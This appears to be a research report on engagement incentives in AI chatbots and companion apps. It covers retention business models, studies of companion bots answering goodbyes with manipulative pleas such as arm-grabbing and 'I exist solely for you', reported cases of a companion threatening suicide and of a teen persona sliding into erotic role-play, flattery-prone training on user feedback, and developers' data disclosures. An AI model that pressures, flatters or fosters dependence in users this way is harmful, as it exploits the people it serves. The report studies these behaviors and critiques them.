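At $10 a month, the average subscriber brings in $50 in total if 80% of subscribers renew each month, and about $67, a third more, if 85% do. Companion apps have a lot to gain from keeping more users because, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, their session lengths are comparable to those of gaming platforms but they lose many users in the long run.

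Under a flat subscription, longer conversations add computing costs but no direct revenue, whereas advertising rewards them because they have room for more ads. Companies can also use information from conversations to choose which ads to show people elsewhere. Fortune (2025) described an October 2025 Meta announcement as the first large step toward making AI chats part of its core ad business. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said that May that the assistant would eventually earn money through ads or subscriptions.

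### Features that people design

A streak counts the days in a row that someone has used an app and goes back to zero if they miss one, so people may open the app just to keep the streak. A notification reminds them to come back. Both can raise retention even if the chatbot doesn't improve. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) classes such tactics as *attention-capture* patterns when they increase use "against the person's will". It distinguishes these from *social* patterns, which appeal to feelings, for example by mentioning "the love that we shared".

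Companion apps can send notifications that appear as messages from the character. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. One woman recalled that while she was visiting her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was "with a person and not me right now".

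Documents that Business Insider saw in 2025 describe a project called Omni, in which Meta worked with a data labeling firm, Alignerr, to train AI Studio characters to message users first. The project aimed to improve user retention, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta trains AI bots that initiate conversations themselves* (2025). BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduces a sample message in which a character called the Maestro of Movie Magic asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks. Meta confirmed that it was testing such follow-ups.

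The Decoder reported that a character could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. These rules limit nagging, but they also direct the messages to recently active users, who are probably the easiest to bring back. In Omni, people set the rules for when a character may write, but the model had to learn what to write through training.

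In 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* describes Ani, an anime girl designed to flirt with the user, and Rudi, a red panda who tells bedtime stories. Ani has affection levels like those in dating games, and users who win her over unlock more intimate behavior. This gives users a goal that takes repeated conversations to reach. 404 Media reported that Grok's website later exposed the written instructions for Ani and other personas. xAI therefore scripted at least part of what these characters do. The instructions don't show whether xAI judges the companions by session length, return visits or subscriptions.

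A script doesn't fully control a character. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that in long conversations, the teen-facing version of Rudi, a Grok companion, began replying in the voices of the adult companions and gave access to erotic role-play. xAI presumably didn't intend this.

Replika has sold intimacy more directly, by including romantic relationship settings in its paid subscription. The paywall brings in revenue, but its effect on retention isn't public. Users can become very attached to what they pay for. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that some users reacted as if they were grieving when Replika removed erotic role-play. Other apps compete on the same feature. One man told Chen and Hiniker he was drawn to a rival app, Kindroid, because it let him create explicit images and Replika didn't.

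### How companions answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives it one more chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* searched real conversations for 60 goodbye expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half.

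The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative and agreed almost every time.

| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads | Sold premium add-ons |
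|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The researchers chose Flourish, a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, because they expected it to behave differently. Its result shows that a companion app can let people end a conversation, but one such app isn't enough to tell whether the business model, the instructions or the training made the difference. Advertising alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Chai also showed ads and had the lowest rate of the first five.

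The test probably made some replies more likely. Leaving after four exchanges is abrupt, and a human friend might also ask, "You're leaving already?" This type of reply was the most common. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, and their creators may have written some of them to be clingy. Replies such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" and descriptions of grabbing the user's arm are harder to excuse.

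### Extra messages, anger and curiosity

The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. After that, participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

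In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read an exchange with an imaginary companion app that included one of these replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
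| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used several tactics. The researchers also found a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, in 3% of manipulative replies, but didn't test it.)

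All five replies kept people longer than the polite farewell. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is high because people who got the polite farewell sent almost nothing. The most effective reply gained only about three messages and 82 seconds. Participants also left because the experiment told them to, so they may have been easier to keep than someone who really had to go.

The "one more thing" reply, which the researchers classed as playing on the fear of missing out, worked through curiosity. They read 50 conversations per tactic in which the person had written back. In the conversations with this reply, everyone was curious about what came next. Arm-grabbing replies provoked the most pushback, with a third of those who answered objecting, for example by asking, "Are you threatening me?" In the statistical analysis, anger helped explain why people sent more messages after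 the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained neither. Across all five tactics, about 43% of those who answered were polite, and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the "one more thing" reply depends on rapport. It worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it could work on users who haven't had weeks to grow attached to an app.

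Rewarding a chatbot for getting another message would therefore favor even the arm-grabbing reply over a kind goodbye. Rewarding it for return visits might correct this, because people said coercive or needy replies would make them want to quit.

The "one more thing" reply drew the most extra messages, and people were no more inclined to quit after reading it than after the neutral farewell, even though they rated it as more manipulative. If a chatbot learned this tactic from training on continued conversation, checking retention therefore probably wouldn't lead the developer to remove it.

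The evidence on quitting is weaker than the evidence on extra messages, because it comes from people who read one exchange and imagined using the app. The neutral farewell in that experiment was also curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the milder tactics look better. Users might also get annoyed within a week if a companion had one more thing to say every night.

### Did anyone design the plea?

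A chatbot's plea not to leave could come from the developer's instructions, the person who created the character, novels and chat logs in the model's training data, or a reward for continued conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* does not establish which.

Chai has published the most about training on whether users keep talking, yet in the audit it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them. This is some evidence that such training isn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule it out as a cause, because Chai's current mix of training signals isn't public. Training on user signals can also make a chatbot end conversations too soon, as happened when Meta trained its assistant on hearts.

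Individual cases are just as ambiguous. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she tried to break up with her Character.AI companion, it threatened suicide. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man from a book the woman hadn't read, so the threat might have come from the book, the model or both. Another participant, who used ChatGPT as a companion, told it he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. ChatGPT isn't a companion app, but his earlier messages may have led it to act like one.

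A developer could find the cause by sending the same goodbyes to a model before and after training on a signal, with and without the character's instructions. The instructions would be the cause if the pleas appeared only when they were included, and the signal would be the cause if the pleas appeared without instructions but only after the training. Outsiders usually have neither the instructions nor the earlier model. The instructions for Grok's personas leaked, but their training is still obscure. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI 0 for disclosing which usage data it trains on.

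### What benchmarks can isolate

Outsiders can still test a model separately from its app. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts, written with help from language models and designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Three of the tested models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, judged all the replies. One category, "user retention", covers attempts to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. On average, 77% of replies to prompts in this category did this, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

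Despite the category's name, nobody measured whether users stayed or came back. The prompts were designed to provoke bad responses, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current chatbots behave.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. Some of the models were released as recently as September 2026. One of the study's nine rules forbids *engagement hooks*, which prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 broke this rule in about 36% of the relevant checks, and Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate. Across all nine rules, Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%.

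These rates overstate how often the models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that had already led older models to break them. Verdicts on engagement hooks are also unstable. They changed in 14 of 36 comparisons when the researchers reworded some messages without changing their meaning.

A company can release a model that rarely tries to prolong a conversation and still sell a character that does. Grok did well when the researchers gave the models no instructions beyond the user's message, but Ani comes with a written persona.

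The results were much worse in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5, also one of the ten, played users who pressed for a bad reply for up to six turns. The models avoided inviting further interaction only 1.7% of the time, which would be one of the 60 conversations that the benchmark's design gives each behavior.

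This result probably reflects the criterion as much as the models, since nearly every assistant will fail if a routine offer of more help counts as an invitation. Other failures are more troubling. When a simulated user complained about their sister, Gemini 3.7 Flash eventually called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

In both examples of dependence, the user may be leading the chatbot. *CoMPASS* (2026) is designed to help separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. In its dependency scenario, a simulated user first defers to the chatbot on minor matters and eventually struggles to decide anything without it. In a control version, the user avoids moving toward attachment or dependence. If the chatbot still encourages closeness, the user's messages are less likely to be the cause.

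### Comfort without pressure

Companions also help some people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* cites research led by the same author, which found that companions can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, considered his companion worth $40 because talking to it helped his mental health. Another was on a trip when her companion recommended a restaurant and claimed to have eaten there. She knew the story was invented, but it still comforted her and made her feel less lonely.

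But the evidence on relationships is mixed. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomized trial in which companion chatbots took time and energy away from some participants' relationships with other people. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots for companionship tended to keep doing so, as did heavy users, which could mean that they kept finding comfort in the chatbots or that they had become dependent on them.

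Relieving loneliness is a good reason to offer companion chatbots, but it doesn't justify trying to keep users talking after they say goodbye. In the third farewell experiment, people who were told there was "one more thing" stayed longer than people who got a polite farewell, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than that group did.

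## How can developers use these signals without rewarding influence?

A developer could avoid rewarding influence by training only on paid annotators' judgments, but would lose evidence that only users have. An annotator might approve a well-written letter to Ana's landlord without knowing that it gives the wrong date for the end of her lease. Han and colleagues add that annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study with eBay, also considers users' feedback potentially more representative, but notes that there are no official standards for the tools that collect it.

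### Learning from what users say next

Users often explain in their next message how a reply failed, while a thumbs-down shows only that it did. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were new attempts at an earlier request that included feedback, such as a correction, and only 1.25% were praise.

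The first method turns a correction into a training pair. If Ana says a draft is too stiff, the model rewrites it to address her complaint. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. But the rewrite may include details Ana hadn't given when the model wrote the original, such as the date her lease ended, and training on it could teach the model to guess.

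The second method covers requests that got no feedback. A language model summarizes the user's past conversations in a short description called a *persona*, which might say that the user likes statistics. The chatbot writes 64 replies, and a reward model that can see the persona picks the best and worst as the training pair:

$$y^+ = \arg\max_n r(y_n \mid x, p) \qquad y^- = \arg\min_n r(y_n \mid x, p)$$

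Here $x$ is the conversation, $p$ is the persona and $y_n$ is the $n$th reply.

The team trained a small Llama model with each method and had an AI judge compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Replies the judge preferred to ChatGPT's |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with it | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
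| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came without using any information about the user. Rewriting alone produced a gain of 13.8 points, and feedback added another 5.7. Personas added 3.4 points to the 15.4 gained without them. Ten human participants preferred the two full methods to the untrained model 72.6% and 74% of the time, but they did not compare them with the versions that lacked feedback or personas.

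The first method also depended on a filter that used reward models to discard poor training data, including rewrites that scored below the original. Without the filter, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filter can reject a harmful correction, but if its reward models score flattery highly, flattering rewrites will pass.

### Can a user's history become a new route to influence?

The personas that Jin and colleagues analyzed mostly described style. For example, 84.5% of a sample of users preferred a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. Matching someone's preferred tone is fairly harmless, but a persona can contain much more. After Ana has complained about her friend for weeks, her persona might include that she values support and dislikes being second-guessed. The reward model could then score agreement higher for her than for other users.

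Giving the chatbot descriptions of its users would strengthen influence through ratings, because the chatbot could flatter the users who like flattery without annoying the rest. The simulated chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained used similar descriptions to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful advice.

Influence through changes in the user is less of a concern in these experiments because the conversations were already over and the reward for a reply didn't count anything the user did later. But Jin and colleagues hope to run their method continuously on a deployed model. If the chatbot made Ana more dependent, her updated persona might list that dependence as a preference, and the reward model would then favor replies that suit it. Developers could reduce both risks by limiting personas to things like format and level of expertise.

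### How reliable are follow-up messages?

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found feedback in 77 of the 223 conversations they read. Only 43% of the passages flagged by their automatic method matched the human labels, and the method missed 42% of the feedback people had found. Applied to a million conversations, it produced 173,859 examples of feedback, with about 15 negative examples for every positive one. The researchers suggest that people correct a chatbot to get a better answer but gain little by thanking it.

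Models trained on the positive examples won at least 69% of comparisons with their original versions. However, the original versions had no chat training, so almost any set of decent replies would probably have helped.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger improvement in a game where a person describes abstract shapes and a model selects them. After each round, the model judged from the person's later messages which of its moves had been right, and the researchers trained it on those moves. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The original model, tested again in the last round, scored only 33%, so the improvement wasn't just due to players getting better at describing shapes.

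The game is an unusually favorable case because players are satisfied only if the model picks the right shapes, whereas Ana might be most satisfied with bad advice about her friend. Praise can even reward harmful behavior. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a chatbot for complying with improper requests, and that the messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

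Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model answer requests that had originally drawn complaints, both with and without being shown the complaint. In one dataset, a reward model rated the answers written with the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even when it was given the complaint too.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) attributes such results to the automated judges. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the version with feedback resolved the complaint, an AI judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

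The real conversations are a weak test, because a complaint counted as resolved if the new reply did what the user had asked, and only one version had seen the request. If Ana had complained that the chatbot didn't take her side, taking her side would count as a success. The stronger evidence comes from good replies in which the researchers planted errors, so they knew the right answer. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small one's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

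Before testing the real complaints, the team removed those that reflected only one user's wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A model classified 47.9% of the feedback as feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question. This filter could also remove some demands for agreement.

Another approach doesn't label feedback at all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message, $o$, and measure how this changes the probability of each word piece $y_i$ in its earlier reply:

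$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before $y_i$. Training makes $y_i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a user asks for only a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint makes the extra words less likely, while an unrelated next message would change little.

The method modestly improved an eight-billion-parameter model on every benchmark in the main test, but the researchers warn that it can't distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback. It would probably also make candid words less likely if Ana answered them with "I thought you were on my side". Giving the model principles for interpreting feedback, as the researchers suggest, might help.

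### Taking the changed user out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove a system's incentive to change people. It calls something *delicate* if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm, as with someone's political beliefs. The system still earns reward for its actions, but the reward is calculated as if the delicate part had developed as it would have by default.

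In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary reward favors pushing the person into a river. The path-specific reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so the robot gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

For a chatbot, the objective would be

$$J_{\text{path}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(\bar\theta_t, a_t)\right]$$

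where $a_t$ is a reply and $\bar\theta_t$ is the state the user would have been in by default.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes penalizing changes in users' preferences. The system scores each recommendation by the user's current preferences, their original ones, and the ones they would have developed "naturally", then adds the three scores. Changing the user's preferences still raises the first score but may lower the other two.

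Both ideas can be applied to the earlier example of Ana's friend. The useful reply earned 2.4 expected likes over ten days. The reliance reply earned 2.9, made up of 0.5 for the reply itself and 2.4 from later visits. Assume that by default users would have stayed independent and made 3 later visits, and that they like 60% of later replies. With attachment held at that level, the reliance reply earns

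$$0.5 + 3 \times 0.6 = 2.3$$

The penalty averages this figure, counted twice, with the original 2.9, because users' original and natural states are the same here. (Dividing by three doesn't change which reply wins.)

| What the developer counts | Useful reply | Reliance reply, 50% like it | Reliance reply, 70% like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likes | 2.4 | **2.9** | **3.1** |
| Likes with an equal-weight penalty | 2.4 | **2.5** | **2.7** |
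| Likes with attachment held at its default | **2.4** | 2.3 | **2.5** |

The path-specific objective removes the benefit of making users attached, so the useful reply ranks higher in the first case. The penalty only reduces that benefit. To reverse the result, the developer would have to weight each of the other two scores more than 2.5 times as heavily as the first score.

Neither method helps if 70% of users like the reply that encourages reliance, because that reply wins on its own rating even after developers remove all the later effects of attachment. Both methods address influence that earns reward by changing the user, but not influence that earns it directly through ratings.

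### What the developer would have to know

A path-specific objective requires the developer to decide which changes in the user are off limits and estimate what would have happened without them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default system, assuming a rule for how people normally change, or treating the user as if they never changed. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate beyond a single step. An A/B test can show how often people return to each of two chatbots, but not how often they would return to one if they had the level of attachment the other would have produced.

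The penalty requires estimates of users' preferences over time and a model of how those preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues approximate natural changes in preferences by showing users random recommendations. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, since random replies would make no sense. A developer could use a plain, unemotional chatbot as the baseline, but it would influence people too.

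Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users in a setting designed to reward manipulation. The penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, while the score based on users' original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but a company might not accept a 30% drop.

Users can still change even when a system has no incentive to change them. In a recommender simulation, the path-specific objective slowed changes in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but interests still drifted because users came to like whatever they saw. People could likewise become attached to a warm chatbot that isn't rewarded for attachment, as happened in the month-long warmth experiment.

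The developer also has to separate attachment from ordinary loyalty, although a loyal user and a dependent one may look the same in chat logs. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but let the recommender earn loyalty, because they assumed that good service is a fair way to keep users.

### What company safeguards block

The safeguards that Meta and OpenAI have described are easier to use, partly because they require no model of how users change.

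| Safeguard | Influence through ratings | Influence through a changed user |
|---|---|---|
| Small weight on the signal (Meta AI) | Weakened | Little effect if return visits decide releases |
| Cap on reward-model win rates (Meta's AI characters) | Slowed | Slowed at most |
| User-signal models only for ranking replies (Meta's AI characters) | Weakened | Little effect if engagement decides releases |
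| Testers can block a launch (OpenAI) | Blocked if testers notice it | Mostly missed if it takes weeks |

A small weight works best when another reward counteracts the influence. If two replies are equally helpful and safe, even a tiny weight on hearts will give a higher reward to the one that gets more hearts.

A cap on win rates limits the change in each release but not the total change across releases. Suppose eight releases in a row each beat the previous one 60% of the time according to the same reward model. In the standard formula, each gain is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points. If the gains add up, the last version would beat the starting model about 96% of the time. But Nie and colleagues kept retraining their reward models, so the real total is harder to calculate. The cap also applies equally whether replies become more useful or more manipulative.

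Using a signal only to rank replies makes new manipulative tactics less likely, but some of the candidates may already be clingy or flattering.

Developers can also use these signals to decide whether to release a new model. Han and colleagues propose blocking models that are predicted to receive heart reactions at a lower rate than the current one, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. But if the current model gets some of its hearts through flattery, this rule could block a less flattering replacement. A fixed minimum rate would be safer than requiring each version to match the last.

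Of the four safeguards, only human testers can recognize influence directly, but they could easily miss behavior that only a few susceptible users see. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early, but people who volunteer may be unusually enthusiastic about ChatGPT.

Developers could also use signals mainly to find failures. They would investigate when a user corrects the chatbot or return visits drop suddenly, and reviewers who don't know which reply the user preferred would judge the fix. The developer would learn about Ana's wrong date without rewarding the chatbot for agreeing with her about her friend. This approach would miss flattery that nobody complains about, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of conversations that seemed to go well.

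## What do developers disclose about using conversations and feedback?

Outsiders can rarely tell which safeguards a company uses, because companies publish more about the data they collect than about what they do with it. A company can be open about a user signal at five levels. For Ana's thumbs-up on the letter to her landlord, they would look like this:

| Level | What the company would tell Ana |
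|---|---|
| Collection | We record your thumbs-up. |
| Training | We may train our models on your conversation. |
| Role | We reward models for earning a thumbs-up, or we use thumbs-ups to choose which model to release. |
| Weight | This is how much thumbs-ups count next to everything else. |
| Effect | Training on thumbs-ups changed the model's behavior in these ways. |

Knowing whether a company collects her conversations and trains on them helps Ana decide what to type. To judge whether training encourages the chatbot to agree with her about her friend, she would also need to know the role, weight and effect of signals such as ratings. A company can disclose a signal's effect without its weight. OpenAI, for example, has described an effect of thumbs ratings without saying how much weight they have.

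Weight is harder to disclose than it seems. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several rewards, one reward's share of the influence on training is roughly

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i s_i}{\sum_j w_j s_j}$$

where $w_i$ is its weight and $s_i$ is how much its score typically varies between replies to the same prompt. Suppose thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.1 and scores that vary by 5 points, while the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and varies by 0.5 points. The thumbs reward then has a share of 0.5/0.95, or about 53%. The company could truthfully say that thumbs make up only 10% of the weight.

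### What the terms allow

Privacy notices and help pages mostly cover data collection and model training. The current rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews the policies that applied in May 2025, and is the source for details marked 2025.

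| Assistant | Trains on chats by default | Opt-out | Retention | Minors | Feedback after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | In settings | No fixed limit (2025); temporary chats up to 30 days | 13 and over (2025); parents can control training on linked accounts | Submits the whole conversation |
| Claude | Yes, but asks users to choose | In settings | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Adults only (2025) | Submits the whole conversation, kept up to 5 years |
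| Gemini | Yes | In settings, but some connected apps stop working | 18 months by default; 72 hours after an opt-out | Trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in (2025) | Submits the last 24 hours of chats, kept up to 3 years |
| Meta AI | Yes | Only in some countries | As long as Meta needs the data (2025) | 13 and over, with no stated exclusion from training (2025) | Most users can't opt out |
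| Copilot (2025) | Yes | Yes | Limited, with exceptions | No training on signed-in users under 18 | Not stated |

Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could refuse to let Meta train on their data. Comparitech, a consumer guide, adds that even there, objecting doesn't completely prevent the training.

Feedback can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If Ana has turned off training in Gemini and then sends feedback on the letter, Google also collects her other chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. When a user sends feedback to Anthropic, it stores the whole conversation but removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Anthropic may also train on a conversation from a business account if someone submits it with the thumbs buttons.

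This also biases the data, because from people who opt out, a company mainly gets the conversations they chose to rate.

The opt-outs have other exceptions. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a program for sensitive cybersecurity work, whatever the user's setting. Anthropic may still use conversations that its systems flag for safety review. Google can still turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services after a user opts out.

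Someone who opts out of training and never rates a reply could still influence which model a company releases, if the company counts their return visits when it compares models in A/B tests. OpenAI describes its setting as a choice about whether conversations help train its models, and doesn't mention A/B tests. Google keeps information about how often someone uses Gemini until they delete their Google account, which is longer than it keeps their chats by default. It says it creates usage metrics to tailor the experience, but doesn't say whether it also uses them to choose models.

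### Anthropic's change in August 2025

Under an earlier, stricter version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on a conversation only if its systems had flagged it, the user had reported it (for example, through the feedback buttons), or the user had opted in. A rating was therefore one of the few ways an ordinary conversation could enter training.

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced new rules for training on chats and retaining data in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). A pop-up asked existing users whether the company could train on their new and resumed chats, and they had to choose by October 8 to keep using Claude. The deadline was originally September 28, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for people who agreed, and applied the five-year period to feedback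 from all users, including those who declined.

Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user turns the setting off. Both descriptions are fair. A question that users must answer is more visible than a switch in a settings menu, but many people will click through it without reading, leaving the default in place.

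The change affected how much data Anthropic could train on. The company said the data would improve skills such as coding and reasoning and help it detect misuse. It didn't say whether ratings or return visits would serve as rewards, so users couldn't tell from this which behavior the training would encourage.

### Meta's chats and advertising

Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 it would also use people's interactions with its AI to choose the ads and posts it shows them. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. Fortune reported that the only way to avoid this was not to use Meta AI. The change excluded the EU and the UK and didn't apply to earlier chats, according to MacRumors (2025).

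Meta said it doesn't use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show people ads. As worded, that promise doesn't cover using those conversations to recommend posts or train models.

*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares Facebook's new privacy policy with the old one. The policy now lists prompts, replies, requested actions and feedback among the data Meta collects, and developing its AI among the purposes. It no longer explains what information Meta uses to decide which ads to show or which factors personalize the Facebook feed.

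If one of Meta's chatbots asks someone what they do on weekends, the answer can now help Meta sell ads, though none of this shows that Meta trains its chatbots to draw out such details. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if that changes. Claude remained ad-free as of July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

### What the Stanford study found

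King and colleagues examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They collected 28 documents by following links from each company's main privacy policy and creating an account with each chatbot to see what new users are shown. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's work.

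The researchers concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default, while business customers' data is usually exempt. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats. Important details were scattered across many pages. For example, the researchers had to read six documents to learn OpenAI's practices. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

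Only Anthropic and Google clearly stated in these documents that they train on user feedback. The researchers marked OpenAI and Meta as "not specified". But OpenAI had said that same month, in a blog post about sycophancy, that it used thumbs ratings as a reward, and Meta's character team had already built models to predict thumbs and heart reactions. The study excluded technical documents such as model cards because consumers are unlikely to know about them.

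Some of the study's findings about individual companies are less certain than its abstract suggests. Amazon's written policies didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Their table lists Amazon's default as "not specified", and they contradict themselves on whether Amazon accepts teenagers. They also had no category for regenerations, session length or return visits, so the study can't show how openly companies discuss those signals.

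### "We do not optimize for time spent"

OpenAI has made more specific promises about engagement in public statements than in its privacy terms. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Its announcement of advertising plans, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), was more categorical: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

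A company can keep this promise and still try to make its chatbot a habit. Suppose someone uses ChatGPT for 40 minutes on three days a week, and after an update uses it for 15 minutes every day. Their weekly time falls from 120 minutes to 105, but they now use it on seven days instead of three. A team that selected models by daily use would prefer the update, even though it would be rejected by a team that selected by time spent.

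OpenAI said in the August post that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, it set a target for daily active users. That target doesn't contradict either statement about time spent, but readers would have been wrong to conclude from those statements that OpenAI doesn't pursue engagement.

The word "optimize" is also ambiguous. It could refer to rewards in training, to the measures used to decide on a release, or to features such as notifications. In its August post, OpenAI said it "changed how we use feedback" after the sycophantic update, but not which signals it changed or by how much. In January, the company wrote that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, but did not explain how it measures helpfulness.

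Some of OpenAI's actions support its statements. It began showing break reminders in long sessions, which a company interested only in how long people use its product would have little reason to do, though nobody outside the company can tell how many people take the breaks. It also planned to keep ads out of conversations about mental health and out of accounts it believed belonged to minors.

Advertising could make the promises harder to keep. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that commercial incentives could erode the early safeguards, Communicate reported. In March 2026, OpenAI said its ad pilot had shown no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. It cited these results as support for expanding the pilot to more countries, but didn't define the trust metrics or publish the figures.

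### Rules for behavior and records of training

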